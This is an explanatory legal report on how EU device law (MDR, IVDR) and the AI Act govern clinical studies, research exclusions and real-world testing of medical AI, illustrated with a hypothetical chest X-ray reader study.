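# Clinical studies, real-world testing and regulatory sandboxes for medical AI in the EU

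## How medical AI is studied in patients before it is sold

Medical AI is artificial intelligence that works as a medical device or diagnostic test, or as part of one. Examples include software that marks possible tumours on a scan and a program that estimates the risk of sepsis from a blood sample. Three EU regulations are relevant to medical AI. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), covers medical devices, including software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment. Regulation (EU) 2017/746, the IVDR, covers in vitro diagnostic devices, which examine specimens such as blood or tissue outside the body. Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, covers AI systems in all sectors and addresses risks that the two device laws do not explicitly address, such as biased training data and unpredictable behaviour.

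To sell a device in the EU, a manufacturer generally needs to put the CE marking on it, declaring that it meets the applicable rules. The manufacturer checks this itself for the simplest devices, but for the rest it needs a notified body, an independent organisation officially designated to assess products. Either way, the manufacturer must normally show safety and performance with clinical data, though not necessarily from a new study. Article 61 of the MDR requires a study on patients only for implants and for class III, the highest risk class, and allows exceptions even for these. Other manufacturers must justify the level of evidence they offer, and they may rely on published results for an equivalent device. New software often has no equivalent, in which case the manufacturer has to test it on people. Such a trial is called a clinical investigation under the MDR and a performance study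 under the IVDR.

### Which medical AI counts as high-risk

The AI Act's main duties fall on providers of high-risk AI systems. The provider is whoever develops a system and markets it under its own name, which for medical AI usually means the device manufacturer. Under Article 6(1), medical AI is high-risk if it is itself a device or a safety component of one, and if a notified body must assess that device. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), made up of Member State representatives, applied these conditions to the device classes in a joint FAQ with the Artificial Intelligence Board, its counterpart for the AI Act. The FAQ is not binding, and its list of classes is not exhaustive.

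| Type of product | Notified body needed, so high-risk under Article 6(1) | No notified body, so not high-risk under Article 6(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Devices under the MDR | Everything in classes IIa, IIb and III; class I devices that are sterile, measure something or are reusable surgical instruments; Annex XVI products, which have no medical purpose | All other class I devices |
| Tests under the IVDR | Everything in classes B, C and D; sterile products in class A | Non-sterile products in class A |
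| Devices and tests that a hospital makes for its own use | None | All |

Diagnostic software is rarely exempt. Under Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR, software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs at least in class IIa. It belongs in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The MDCG has pointed out that the device class determines whether the AI is high-risk, but high-risk status does not raise the device class.

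For part of 2026, it was unclear whether devices would stay under these duties. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but mostly only through the sector's own law to products in Section B. On 26 March, the European Parliament adopted amendments that would have moved the Section A laws, including the MDR and IVDR, to Section B, according to *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* by the Portuguese innovation institute IPN. Talks between the EU institutions failed on 28 April. The 6 May deal left medical technology under both the AI Act and the device laws, according to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of the trade association MedTech Europe.

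The result was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. It removed only machinery from Section A, so devices remain there. Device makers gained time, because the high-risk duties for Annex I products now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also adopt delegated acts specifying where providers may set aside an AI Act duty because a Section A law already protects people equally well. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. This last change helps the maker of a minor feature inside a scanner, but not a company whose AI is the device. A separate proposal of December 2025, which the law firm Taylor Wessing discussed in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed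 as high risk*, would make the device rules the primary framework but is not yet law.

### A chest X-ray reader

A hypothetical example is software that reads chest X-rays and alerts the radiologist to a suspected collapsed lung or tumour. It is class IIb and has no CE mark. The manufacturer wants to try it for 14 months in hospitals in two Member States and use the results for certification. The manufacturer will also be the study's sponsor, the person or body that initiates and manages a study and arranges its financing.

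A notified body must assess class IIb software, so this product is high-risk under the AI Act. If the first patient enrols in April 2027, the study will end in June 2028 and certification will follow. The manufacturer will almost certainly reach the market after 2 August 2028, so it should plan for the Act's duties from the start.

Hospitals may use the software in the study without a CE mark because the MDR's definitions of marketing exclude investigational devices, which are devices being assessed in a clinical investigation. The sponsor needs a different kind of permission.

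### From the plan to the first patient

Under Articles 62 to 80 of the MDR, the sponsor first draws up a clinical investigation plan, which describes the study's rationale, objectives, design, statistics and monitoring. For the X-ray reader, the plan must state, among other things, what the software's readings will be compared against and how many patients the comparison needs. The software must already meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements in every respect that the study does not test, so the sponsor must check before involving patients that the program does not crash.

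An ethics committee reviews the study under national law, with at least one lay member taking part. If its negative opinion applies to the whole Member State, the study cannot go ahead there. In separate guidance on clinical investigations, MDCG told sponsors to check national requirements because the MDR does not specify how ethics review should run. The sponsor must also use the national system, such as insurance, for compensating injured participants. A sponsor from outside the EU generally needs a legal representative inside it.

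The sponsor then applies to each Member State where the study will take place. From that point fixed time limits run for both sides.

| Step | Time limit | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|
| State checks scope and completeness (validation) | 10 days from receipt | 5 days |
| Sponsor completes a deficient application | Up to 10 days | Up to 20 days |
| State responds to the completed application | 5 days | 5 days |
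| State authorises the study, where the device needs authorisation | 45 days from validation | 20 days, to consult experts |
| Sponsor puts a substantial modification into effect | 38 days after notifying it | 7 days, to consult experts |
| Sponsor reports a temporary halt or early termination | 15 days, or 24 hours if for safety reasons | None |
| Sponsor reports the end of the study | 15 days | None |
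| Sponsor submits the final report | One year from the end, or three months from a halt or early termination | Later if science requires it and the plan explains why |

If the state does not reply in time, the application counts as valid on the last day of the period. An incomplete application lapses if the sponsor does not complete it in time.

Under Article 70(7), when a study may start after validation depends on the device. For class I devices and non-invasive devices in classes IIa and IIb, the sponsor may start immediately, provided no ethics committee has blocked the study and national law contains no stricter rule. For class III devices and invasive devices in classes IIa and IIb, the sponsor must wait for authorisation while assessors weigh the remaining risks against the expected benefits and examine the sample size, the comparator and the endpoints. With a complete application,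 the wait is at most 55 days, or 80 if the state uses both extensions. The authorisation period pauses whenever the state asks for more information.

The MDR defines an invasive device as one that penetrates the body. Software does not, so under the default rule most software studies can start after validation, and only studies of class III software have to wait longer. The X-ray reader is a non-invasive class IIb device, so its study could start at that point.

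National law can be stricter. Germany requires full authorisation for every class IIb device, invasive or not, according to *Request for authorisation of a clinical investigation* (2022) from BfArM, its federal device authority. For class I and non-invasive class IIa devices, sponsors can start only if ten days pass after validation without an objection. Sponsors also need a favourable ethics opinion before they can apply to BfArM. If Germany is one of the two Member States in the example, its hospitals might enrol their first patients months after those in the other country, even though the software and the plan are the same.

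Article 78 contains a remedy of sorts for multi-country studies, the coordinated assessment. The sponsor files a single application and one Member State leads. That state has 6 days to confirm its role, 10 more to validate the application and 45 to complete its report, and each state then has 5 days to issue its decision. This adds up to 66 days, and for class IIb and III devices the lead state may take another 50 to consult experts. A second state can reject a favourable conclusion only on narrow grounds:

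- participants would receive worse treatment than its normal practice provides;
- the study would break national law;
- it raised concerns about safety or data quality during the assessment.

An unfavourable conclusion binds every state involved.

All Member States were originally required to use this procedure after 27 May 2027. In 2024 the European Union instead tied the date to EUDAMED, its database for medical devices. States that agree to coordinate may do so from six months after the Commission gives notice that the database's module for clinical studies works. The procedure becomes compulsory for all States five years after that notice. It could be slower for the X-ray reader, because Article 78 does not expressly provide a quick start like the one for non-invasive devices.

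### Consent, emergencies and withdrawal

Before a patient joins a study, a qualified member of the study team must interview the patient, explain the risks, the alternatives and the right to leave, and check that the patient has understood. Both then sign and date the consent form. Further conditions protect children, people who cannot consent for themselves, and pregnant or breastfeeding women.

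A patient may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The sponsor may keep using the data it obtained before then, which matters a good deal when a study depends on a complete set of images.

Under the EU's emergency exception in Article 68, doctors may include a patient in a study before seeking consent if a sudden serious condition prevents the patient from consenting and there is no time to ask a legal representative. The study must offer the prospect of direct benefit to the patient, add only minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment, and be possible only in emergencies. The investigator must also not know of any earlier objection by the patient. The team must then seek consent without undue delay, and a patient who refuses may object to the use of data already collected.

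The X-ray reader would probably not meet the "exclusively in emergencies" condition, because most chest X-rays are routine and the sponsor can test the software on patients who can consent. A version built only for unconscious trauma patients would be more likely to meet it. For the general study, it makes sense to exclude people who arrive unable to consent.

### Changes, adverse events and the final report

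The manufacturer may well want to retrain its model during a fourteen-month study. Under Article 75, the sponsor must notify any modification that is likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety, health or rights, or on the reliability of the data. A retrained model that reads images differently would very likely qualify. The sponsor would then have to wait at least 38 days before using the new version, and the statisticians would have to account for the study having tested two different products.

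The sponsor must record every serious adverse event and report without delay those that the device or the study procedure caused or may reasonably have caused. Article 80 sets no fixed number of days for reporting; the deadline depends on how severe the event is. The sponsor must also report a device failure that could have led to serious harm under less fortunate circumstances, even if nobody was hurt. This could apply, for example, when the software fails to flag a collapsed lung but the radiologist happens to notice it. A Member State that finds breaches of the MDR can demand changes to the study, suspend or terminate it, or revoke its authorisation.

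By default, the study ends with the last participant's last visit. Many X-ray patients have no follow-up visit, so the plan should state when the study ends. Whatever the outcome, the sponsor must submit a final report and a summary that the device's intended users can easily understand. Both become public by the time the device is registered, which happens before it goes on sale. If the manufacturer never registers the device, the report and summary become public one year after the sponsor submitted them.

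### Studies after certification and studies for science alone

Once the X-ray reader has its CE mark, lighter rules apply to studies of its approved use. Under Article 74 the sponsor needs no authorisation, and it must notify the Member States only if participants undergo extra procedures that are invasive or burdensome, in which case it must do so 30 days in advance. An additional CT scan might count, but rereading images the hospital has already taken would not. For adverse events the sponsor mostly follows the reporting rules for devices on the market, which set fixed limits of 15 days for a serious incident, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 for a serious threat to public health. If the study goes beyond the approved purpose, for instance by testing the software on children when it was certified for adults, the full procedure applies again.

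Article 82 of the MDR covers investigations that are not meant to support certification, such as a university hospital's study of how radiologists behave when software disagrees with them. These studies must still meet requirements on ethics review, informed consent, data protection and basic device safety, and each Member State adds its own. They are exempt from the MDR authorisation procedure and the duty to publish a final report. Manufacturers cannot use Article 82 to avoid the full procedure, which applies whenever a study forms part of the clinical evaluation for certification. When they later cite existing studies as evidence, they also have to consider whether the sponsors followed the full procedure.

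### Performance studies of diagnostic tests

The IVDR has a similar procedure but sorts studies differently. Article 57 requires that, in all performance studies, the test is safe apart from the aspects under study, participants' rights come first, and the data are sound. Article 58 also requires an application, much like the one under the MDR, for studies that take surgically invasive samples only for the study, involve other additional invasive procedures or risks, or are "interventional", meaning that the results may influence how doctors manage or treat the patient. Studies of companion diagnostics, which identify the patients suited to a particular medicine, also need an application unless they use only left-over samples, in which case the sponsor only has to notify the authority.

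Article 66 sets the same time limits as the MDR, with 10 days for validation, then 45 for authorisation, and 20 more to consult experts. The quick start is much narrower than under the MDR. By default, it is open only to studies that come under Article 58 because of surgically invasive sampling, and only where taking the sample poses no major clinical risk. An interventional study always needs authorisation before it starts, whatever the risk class of the test.

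The reason is that a diagnostic test harms patients mainly through wrong results, since drawing blood is seldom dangerous. If researchers run a sepsis program on stored samples and show the output to nobody, its errors cannot harm the patients. If a doctor sees the output and withholds antibiotics because of it, the same error could kill the patient. The MDR does not divide studies into its two branches on this basis. The X-ray reader can influence treatment as directly as the sepsis program, yet its sponsor may start the study as soon as the application is valid, unless national law is stricter.

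## Where the AI Act leaves research alone, and where that ends

The AI Act also leaves room for research, but through two exclusions rather than by sorting studies as the MDR and the IVDR do. The research exclusion in Article 2(6) covers AI systems and models, together with their output, if they were developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The pre-market exclusion in Article 2(8) covers any research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. The July 2026 amendment changed neither exclusion, as the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

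Placing on the market means the first commercial supply of a system for distribution or use in the EU, even if it is free. Putting into service means supplying a system to a deployer (the body that will use it under its own authority) for first use, or starting to use it oneself for its intended purpose. A hospital can therefore put software into service without selling it. The research exclusion can cover a finished system for years, as long as the system serves only research. The pre-market exclusion also covers a company's work on a future product, but ends at the latest when the product is placed on the market or put into service.

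According to recital 25, in the Act's preamble, the research exclusion is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Recitals are not binding, but they guide the interpretation of the articles. Under recital 25, a product that comes out of excluded research must comply with the Act once somebody markets it or puts it into service. Any AI that researchers use also remains subject to the Act unless it was made solely for research. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that buys a commercial screening tool and uses it only for research. The exclusion does not apply, because the tool's maker did not build it solely for research.

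### What counts as testing in real-world conditions

Article 3(57) defines testing in real-world conditions by four features:

- it is temporary;
- it tests the AI system for its intended purpose;
- it takes place in real-world conditions, outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment;
- it aims to gather reliable and robust data, and to assess and verify whether the system conforms to the AI Act's requirements.

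The definition ends by saying that such testing does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, provided that it meets all the conditions of Article 57, on regulatory sandboxes, or Article 60, on testing outside them. A developer who breaks one of these conditions while testing an unfinished system on patients could face the same duties as the maker of a finished product.

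The Act does not define "real-world conditions". Meszaros and colleagues point out that readers have to infer the meaning from the rules on how such testing must run. That is easy enough for a trial in an emergency department but much harder for software that runs in a hospital without anyone looking at it.

### Five cases

| Case | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A company trains its model on stored scans | Outside the Act under Article 2(8) |
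| The model runs silently on live patients | Unsettled; probably real-world testing if the run tests diagnosis |
| Clinicians see the output in a trial | Real-world testing, so Article 2(8) does not apply |
| A university studies its own model with no commercial aim | Outside the Act under Article 2(6) if the model serves only research |
| A hospital keeps using its own research model in routine care | Inside the Act, but normally not high-risk under Article 6(1) |

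**Training on stored scans.** The manufacturer of the X-ray reader may train and test its model on archived images without complying with the AI Act, even if it intends to sell the result. But to market the software after 2 August 2028, it will have to show that its training, validation and testing data were relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and that it examined them for bias. A company that kept no record of where its scans came from may be unable to show this years later. Wernick and Meding (2025) also conclude, in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, that providers have to start planning for compliance during development.

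**A silent run.** Suppose the X-ray reader now analyses every new scan in a hospital for three months and stores its findings on a server that no clinician can open, so its errors cannot affect anyone's treatment. Meszaros and colleagues argue that this may still be real-world testing, because the definition depends on the software's intended purpose. A developer who checks how well diagnostic software diagnoses is testing it for that purpose, whether or not a doctor sees the result. They would treat a run that checks only hardware, data transfer or resistance to noise as ordinary development.

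There is a respectable argument that a silent run is not real-world testing. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", and the X-ray reader's purpose is to alert a radiologist, which never happens in a silent run. It also seems odd to ask thousands of patients for consent to software that cannot affect their care. And if the hospital copied the same scans to the developer's laboratory each night, the project would look much like training on stored images, since the Act does not specify how old stored data must be. Still, a silent run outside the laboratory produces the "reliable and robust data" mentioned in the definition of real-world testing. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a cautious developer will either analyse exported scans in its own laboratory or include the silent phase in the clinical investigation it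 has to apply for anyway.

The pre-market exclusion does not cover a trial in which clinicians see the output. In the joint FAQ, MDCG took the view that a clinical investigation or performance study of high-risk medical AI constitutes real-world testing. Accuracy is a requirement of the AI Act as well as the MDR and IVDR, so the same readings serve as evidence under the AI Act and the relevant device law. The objection that such a study collects evidence for the MDR or IVDR, while Article 3(57) refers to conformity with the AI Act, is therefore weak in practice. MDCG added that Article 60 leaves the device laws' own rules on such studies in place.

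The clearest example of the research exclusion in Article 2(6) is a university that builds a model to analyse cancer images in its laboratory and never uses it to diagnose patients. However, the lack of a commercial aim is not enough for the exclusion to apply. Meszaros and colleagues conclude that it does not apply if the university buys a company's lung cancer software for the same study, because the company did not develop the software solely for research.

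The exclusion is less certain when the university shows its own model's output to doctors treating patients in a study. Article 2(6) covers output and, unlike Article 2(8), has no exception for real-world testing, so read literally, it would keep the whole trial outside the AI Act. But a doctor who changes a treatment because of the output is using the model for care as well as research, and it is hard to call research the "sole purpose" of that use. To stay safely within the exclusion, a university would need to keep the output away from treatment decisions.

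Publication can also end the exclusion. Machine learning conferences encourage authors to upload their code and models, and Wernick and Meding argue that an upload may amount to placing on the market. Article 2(6) does not mention placing on the market. Whether an upload qualifies depends largely on whether a university that uploads a model for free is engaged in a "commercial activity", a term they consider ambiguous. The Act's separate exclusion for open-source systems does not cover high-risk systems. A team could state that its model is not for clinical use, but under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a statement has no effect if the provider's examples or overall presentation promote the high-risk use.

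### When a hospital keeps its own model

Hospitals often build models for a study and then want to keep using them. Once doctors use such a model in routine care, research is no longer its sole purpose and the hospital has put it into service for its own use, so neither exclusion applies. The hospital is then a provider under the AI Act and the maker of a medical device.

Device law has a special rule for this situation. Under Article 5(5) of the MDR, a health institution in the EU may make and use its own devices without a CE mark or a notified body. The main conditions are:

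- the institution does not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale;
- the device meets the relevant general safety and performance requirements;
- the institution makes and uses it under an appropriate quality management system;
- the institution justifies why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at an appropriate level of performance;
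- the institution documents the design, publishes a declaration about the device, and reviews experience from clinical use.

Article 5(5) of the IVDR is similar and adds a quality standard for the laboratory. Under the condition on equivalent devices, a hospital that built its own X-ray reader will have to explain why its patients still need it if the equivalent commercial reader gets its CE mark.

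Because no notified body assesses these devices, MDCG listed them as not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The hospital therefore avoids the Act's heaviest duties, while a company selling identical software would have to meet them all. The bans on certain AI practices and the transparency duties in Article 50 still apply, whatever the device class. MDCG's list also covers only Article 6(1). A system may still be high-risk under Article 6(2) if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes triage of emergency patients. A hospital that builds its own triage model should therefore expect high-risk duties from 2 December 2027, even though it needs no notified body.

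The hospital also loses its special position if it gives the model to a neighbouring hospital that is a separate legal entity. The hospital that gave the model away then has the same duties as a commercial manufacturer.

### How strictly to read "sole purpose"

A commercial manufacturer can rarely rely on Article 2(6). The maker of the X-ray reader has meant to sell it from the start, so it did not develop the software solely for research, and calling the hospital phase a scientific study does not change that. Under recital 25, product-oriented research falls under the pre-market exclusion. Research units in large companies may be an exception. Wernick and Meding mention commentators who accept that work at units such as Google Health could in some circumstances count as scientific research.

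One argument for reading the research exclusion broadly is that funders often tie research to industry. Some require a company partner even for research with no visible application, and many oblige universities to share results with industry. If any commercial prospect ruled out the exclusion, few medical AI projects would qualify. Meszaros and colleagues add that honest researchers often cannot tell whether their work will have a practical use, and that strict rules could push research abroad or stop non-profit groups from giving their models away. Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also offers some support, since it calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes applied and privately funded work.

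The word "sole" counts against the generous reading, which would also let companies describe product development as science until they were ready to sell. The structure of Article 2 provides another strong argument for the narrow view. Article 2(6) has no exception for real-world testing, so a manufacturer whose product research qualified could test on patients outside the AI Act, and the limit in Article 2(8) would achieve very little.

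The narrow reading restricts most developers less than it seems to, because Article 2(8) still exempts their laboratory work. It most affects academic and charitable groups that finish a system and share it without wanting to sell it.

Neither reading works well when a developer's plans change. Meszaros and colleagues describe a hospital team that starts building a melanoma detector for patients but finishes it purely as a research tool. Read literally, the exclusion does not cover this tool, because the team did not develop it solely for research from the beginning, yet denying the exclusion would serve no obvious purpose. If a research model instead turns out to have commercial value, recital 25 suggests a workable approach in which the developer must comply with the Act when it markets the model, but its earlier research does not become unlawful.

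*What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) reports that no EU law currently defines research in its operative provisions. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a definition to the GDPR, and Wyber expects that it could become a reference point for other EU laws. It would not change the AI Act's requirement that research be the "sole" purpose.

### AI as a tool in medicine trials

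Drug companies use AI to find molecules, choose trial sites and analyse results. Here the AI is a tool for studying a medicine, not the product being studied. The industry federation EFPIA said in 2024 that such AI would likely be exempt and that the European Medicines Agency would oversee it instead, according to Citeline's *AI Used In Drug R&D Likely Exempt From Tough EU AI Rules*.

This is plausible for a model that a company builds and uses only for its own drug research. It is less convincing for general software that the company buys, since recital 25 keeps other AI used in research within the Act. The dispute has limited practical effect for a program that ranks molecules, because such a program is neither a medical device nor on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and so would have few duties even if the Act applied. But software that selects patients for a treatment or sets their dose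 may well be a device or diagnostic test in its own right, and then the trial has to satisfy device law as well as medicines law.

### Guidance from the Commission

The Commission has promised guidelines on both exclusions, but no draft appears to have been published by early December 2026. In a text on the AI omnibus available through IPEX, a platform for exchange between the EU's parliaments, the Commission acknowledged that stakeholders needed guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), including for "pre-clinical research and product development" in medicines and medical devices, and promised to work on it "with priority". In January 2026 the Commission's Interoperable Europe portal repeated that stakeholders had asked for this guidance. The draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with which systems are high-risk. So far the Commission has named health as a subject for guidance but has not taken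 a position on it, and it is unclear from the word "pre-clinical" whether the guidance will cover silent runs in hospitals.

### The rules that apply regardless

Research excluded from the AI Act is still subject to other laws. Article 2(8) requires developers to follow other EU law, and Article 2(9) leaves product safety legislation, including the MDR and IVDR, intact. A university whose model is excluded under Article 2(6) may still be running a clinical investigation. If the study is not meant to support certification, the lighter rules of Article 82 of the MDR and national law apply.

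The GDPR applies from the first scan. A developer that trains on identifiable patient images needs a legal basis and a specific ground for using health data. Removing the names does not lift these requirements if someone can still link the images to the patients. Recital 25 of the AI Act also calls for all research to follow recognised ethical and professional standards. An ethics committee can therefore refuse a silent run that the AI Act does not cover, for instance because the protocol does not explain what the team will do if the software finds a tumour that the radiologist missed.

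## When a clinical study is also real-world testing under the AI Act

Article 60 of the AI Act sets requirements for testing high-risk AI in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox. Lawmakers amended the article in July 2026 but did not settle whether clinical investigations and performance studies must meet these requirements as well as those of the MDR and IVDR. If they must, some studies that the MDR and IVDR allow could not go ahead.

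### What Article 60 requires

A provider may test a high-risk system at any time before marketing it, alone or together with hospitals. Under the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, the provider first writes a real-world testing plan describing the test's objectives, methods, location, population, duration and monitoring. It submits the plan to the market surveillance authority in the Member State where the test will take place. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan and the test as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The provider must also register the test in an EU database and be established or have a legal representative in the EU.

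Under Article 74(3), the market surveillance authority for medical AI is by default the one that already monitors devices on the market. In some countries, a different body authorises clinical investigations.

The main conditions for running the test are:

- it lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, which the provider can extend by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why;
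- participants give informed consent before they take part;
- qualified people at both the provider and the hospital oversee the test;
- it is possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions;
- the provider and the hospital sign an agreement on their roles;
- people who are vulnerable because of age or disability receive appropriate protection.

Article 61 lists what participants must know before they consent. Much of it, such as the purpose, the expected duration and the right to leave without giving a reason, would appear on any study's consent form. The items specific to AI testing are how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded, and the test's EU-wide identification number. Participants who leave may demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, but leaving does not undo what the provider has already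 done.

The authority can demand information and inspect the test without warning. The provider must report any serious incident and reduce the risk immediately. If it does not reduce the risk, it must suspend or end the test. For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits this reporting to breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so device law still governs the reporting of injuries. The provider is liable under EU and national law for any damage it causes during the test.

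### When Article 60 started to apply

According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and to products in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices. The postponement to August 2028 covers only the classification rules and the main high-risk duties in Chapter III, so it does not delay Article 60, which is in Chapter VI.

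"High-risk" in Article 60 is better read as including systems that will be high-risk once the postponed rules apply. These rules include Article 6(1), which makes medical AI high-risk and now applies from 2 August 2028. In the joint FAQ, written when Article 6(1) was due to apply in August 2027, MDCG reasoned that AI in medical devices is not classified as high-risk until that article applies. On that reasoning, Article 60 would not cover any device under Article 6(1) before 2 August 2028. But the classification of Annex III systems is also postponed, to December 2027, so Article 60 would cover no systems at all for over a year after it started to apply.

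The Commission must also adopt an implementing act with the detailed elements of the testing plan, but none appears to exist as of early December 2026. The Commission put the enforcement of rules on general-purpose AI models first in an internal list of priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Until the implementing act is in place, providers have only the AI Act's short definition of the plan to work from. They also have few technical standards to test against. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had come out, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

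### How devices came under Article 60

Article 60 originally covered only Annex III systems. Its first paragraph ended by stating that it was "without prejudice to Union or national law" on real-world tests of high-risk AI related to products under the Annex I laws. Most of those products were outside Article 60 anyway, so the clause mattered mainly for AI that fell under both annexes, such as emergency triage software that is also a medical device.

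In June 2025, MDCG nevertheless said in question 25 of the joint FAQ that a clinical study "constitutes real-world testing". It added that the clause "allows" such testing if it follows the applicable law, including the MDR and IVDR. This is a loose reading, because a clause that leaves other law unaffected does not itself permit anything. The FAQ also misquotes the clause, which refers to products covered by Annex I and does not mention medical devices by name.

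The July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extended Article 60 to all products in Section A and kept the clause. According to Recital 26, the aim is to foster innovation by allowing providers to test these products too, "subject to sufficient safeguards". The recital repeats that other law on such testing is unaffected, but does not explain what happens when that law and Article 60 conflict.

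MDCG and the AI Board described the FAQ as a first set of answers that they would keep updating, but they do not appear to have revised it since the amendment. The consultancy OpenRegulatory still listed MDCG's 2025 text as current in August 2026. The Commission cannot resolve the conflict through the delegated acts due by August 2027 either, because these may limit only the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25.

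### Does device law alone govern clinical studies?

On one reading, a study authorised under the MDR or IVDR needs nothing more under Article 60. A May 2025 draft of the FAQ, *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR)* (2025), attributed this view to MDCG. The draft described the device rules on studies as *lex specialis* (a specific law that takes precedence over a general one) and called for "a single process" for testing investigational devices. The final FAQ does not contain this passage. Mondaq's article on the FAQ, *EU new guidance on the interplay between medical device regulations*, concluded that clinical investigations "remain governed exclusively by the MDR and IVDR", but it was discussing guidance from before the amendment, when this conclusion was easier to support.

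The purpose of the amendment supports this reading. Lawmakers wanted to give companies more freedom to test, so it would be strange if the amendment banned emergency research and device trials of more than a year. Extending Article 60 would still be useful if it did not affect clinical studies, because Section A also includes toys, lifts and radio equipment, which have no comparable system for trials.

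### Do both sets of conditions apply?

The same draft FAQ contained the opposite answer. A passage on monitoring said that Article 60 leaves the MDR and IVDR unaffected and that "all conditions of para 4 apply", meaning those listed in Article 60(4). This sentence is also missing from the final version. No named organisation appears to defend this view publicly now, but it has reasonable support in the Act's wording.

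The clause begins with "This paragraph", so it qualifies paragraph 1, while the requirements on the time limit, consent and reversibility are in paragraph 4. "Without prejudice" also normally means that the other law continues to apply alongside the rule, rather than replacing it. Paragraph 3 uses the same phrase for ethical review, and an ethics committee's approval clearly doesn't exempt a test from the rest of Article 60.

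Another argument is that, on a strict reading of the definition of real-world testing, a device study that ignores Article 60(4) fails the definition's conditions and so counts as putting the software into service. Its sponsor could then face the full high-risk duties for an unfinished product from August 2028. A supporter of the device-law reading would reply that the clause is part of Article 60, so a sponsor that follows device law has met the conditions that apply to it.

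Applying both sets of conditions would have these effects:

| Issue | Under the MDR and IVDR | Added by Articles 60 and 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No fixed maximum | 12 months at most, including the extension |
| Emergencies | Consent may follow inclusion under strict conditions | Consent must come first; the only exception is for law enforcement |
| Withdrawal | Sponsor may keep using data it already has | Participant may demand deletion of personal data |
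| Devices that act by themselves | Assessors weigh risks against benefits | Outputs must be reversible |
| Permission | Device authority, where required, and ethics committee | Market surveillance authority as well |
| Reporting | Serious adverse events and certain device failures | Breaches of fundamental rights obligations as well |

The additional approval and reporting would be a nuisance, though authorities could reduce the work by sharing forms. The other differences affect which studies can take place. Software that helps to treat cardiac arrest would be almost impossible to test, because the patient is unconscious and there is no time to find a representative. An insulin pump that sets its own doses would probably fail the reversibility condition, because nobody can take back insulin once the pump has delivered it. Many studies also need to follow patients for more than a year, although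 a sponsor could argue that the test ends when use of the software ends and that later check-ups do not count.

The MDR and the AI Act conflict directly when a participant withdraws. Annex XV of the MDR requires the sponsor to keep the study documentation for at least ten years, but Article 60(5) of the AI Act lets the participant demand immediate deletion of their personal data. The sponsor could keep anonymous results, but the authority may later need the original image to check why the software missed a tumour.

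These consequences are the best reason to doubt that lawmakers intended both sets of conditions to apply. Article 60a, which the same amendment added for products in Section B, is another reason. It expressly requires tests to comply with sector law and includes a rule for cases where that law would impede testing. If lawmakers had wanted two full sets of conditions for devices, they could have written something similar in Article 60. The device-law reading is therefore more likely to prevail, but a sponsor cannot be sure until the Commission or a court takes a position.

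### Does Article 60 cover only tests that are not clinical studies?

One possible compromise, based on this report's own analysis, is one that no organisation appears to have proposed. The MDR and IVDR would govern everything that qualifies as a clinical investigation or performance study, and Article 60 would cover other real-world tests of medical AI. Those other tests might include a silent run, if the national device authority does not regard it as a clinical investigation. They might also include a test of whether hospital staff can follow the software's logs and switch it off, provided the test does not assess the software's medical performance.

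This would avoid the conflicts in the table and still give Article 60 a role for devices. It fits less well with the FAQ, in which MDCG described clinical studies themselves as real-world testing. It would also impose stricter conditions on some harmless tests than on risky ones. A silent run would need everyone's consent beforehand and have to stop after 12 months, while a trial in which the software influences treatment could run for three years.

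### The 14-month X-ray study

The study of the X-ray reader runs from April 2027 to June 2028 in two Member States. If device law alone applies, or if Article 60 covers only non-clinical tests, the sponsor follows the MDR procedure and the study can run its full length.

If both sets of conditions apply, the sponsor needs its testing plan approved in each country, must register the test, and must notify the authorities before the first six months are over. Reversibility is not a problem, since the radiologist can ignore an alert. The time limit is a problem because, if the hospitals enrol 500 patients a month, the study would have only 6,000 of its planned 7,000 patients when it has to stop after 12 months. It is unclear whether the limit applies to the whole study or to each country separately, since approval is national but the test has a single identification number for the whole EU. If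 Germany's stricter authorisation rules delayed the start there by two months, the German part, counted separately, would fit within 12 months.

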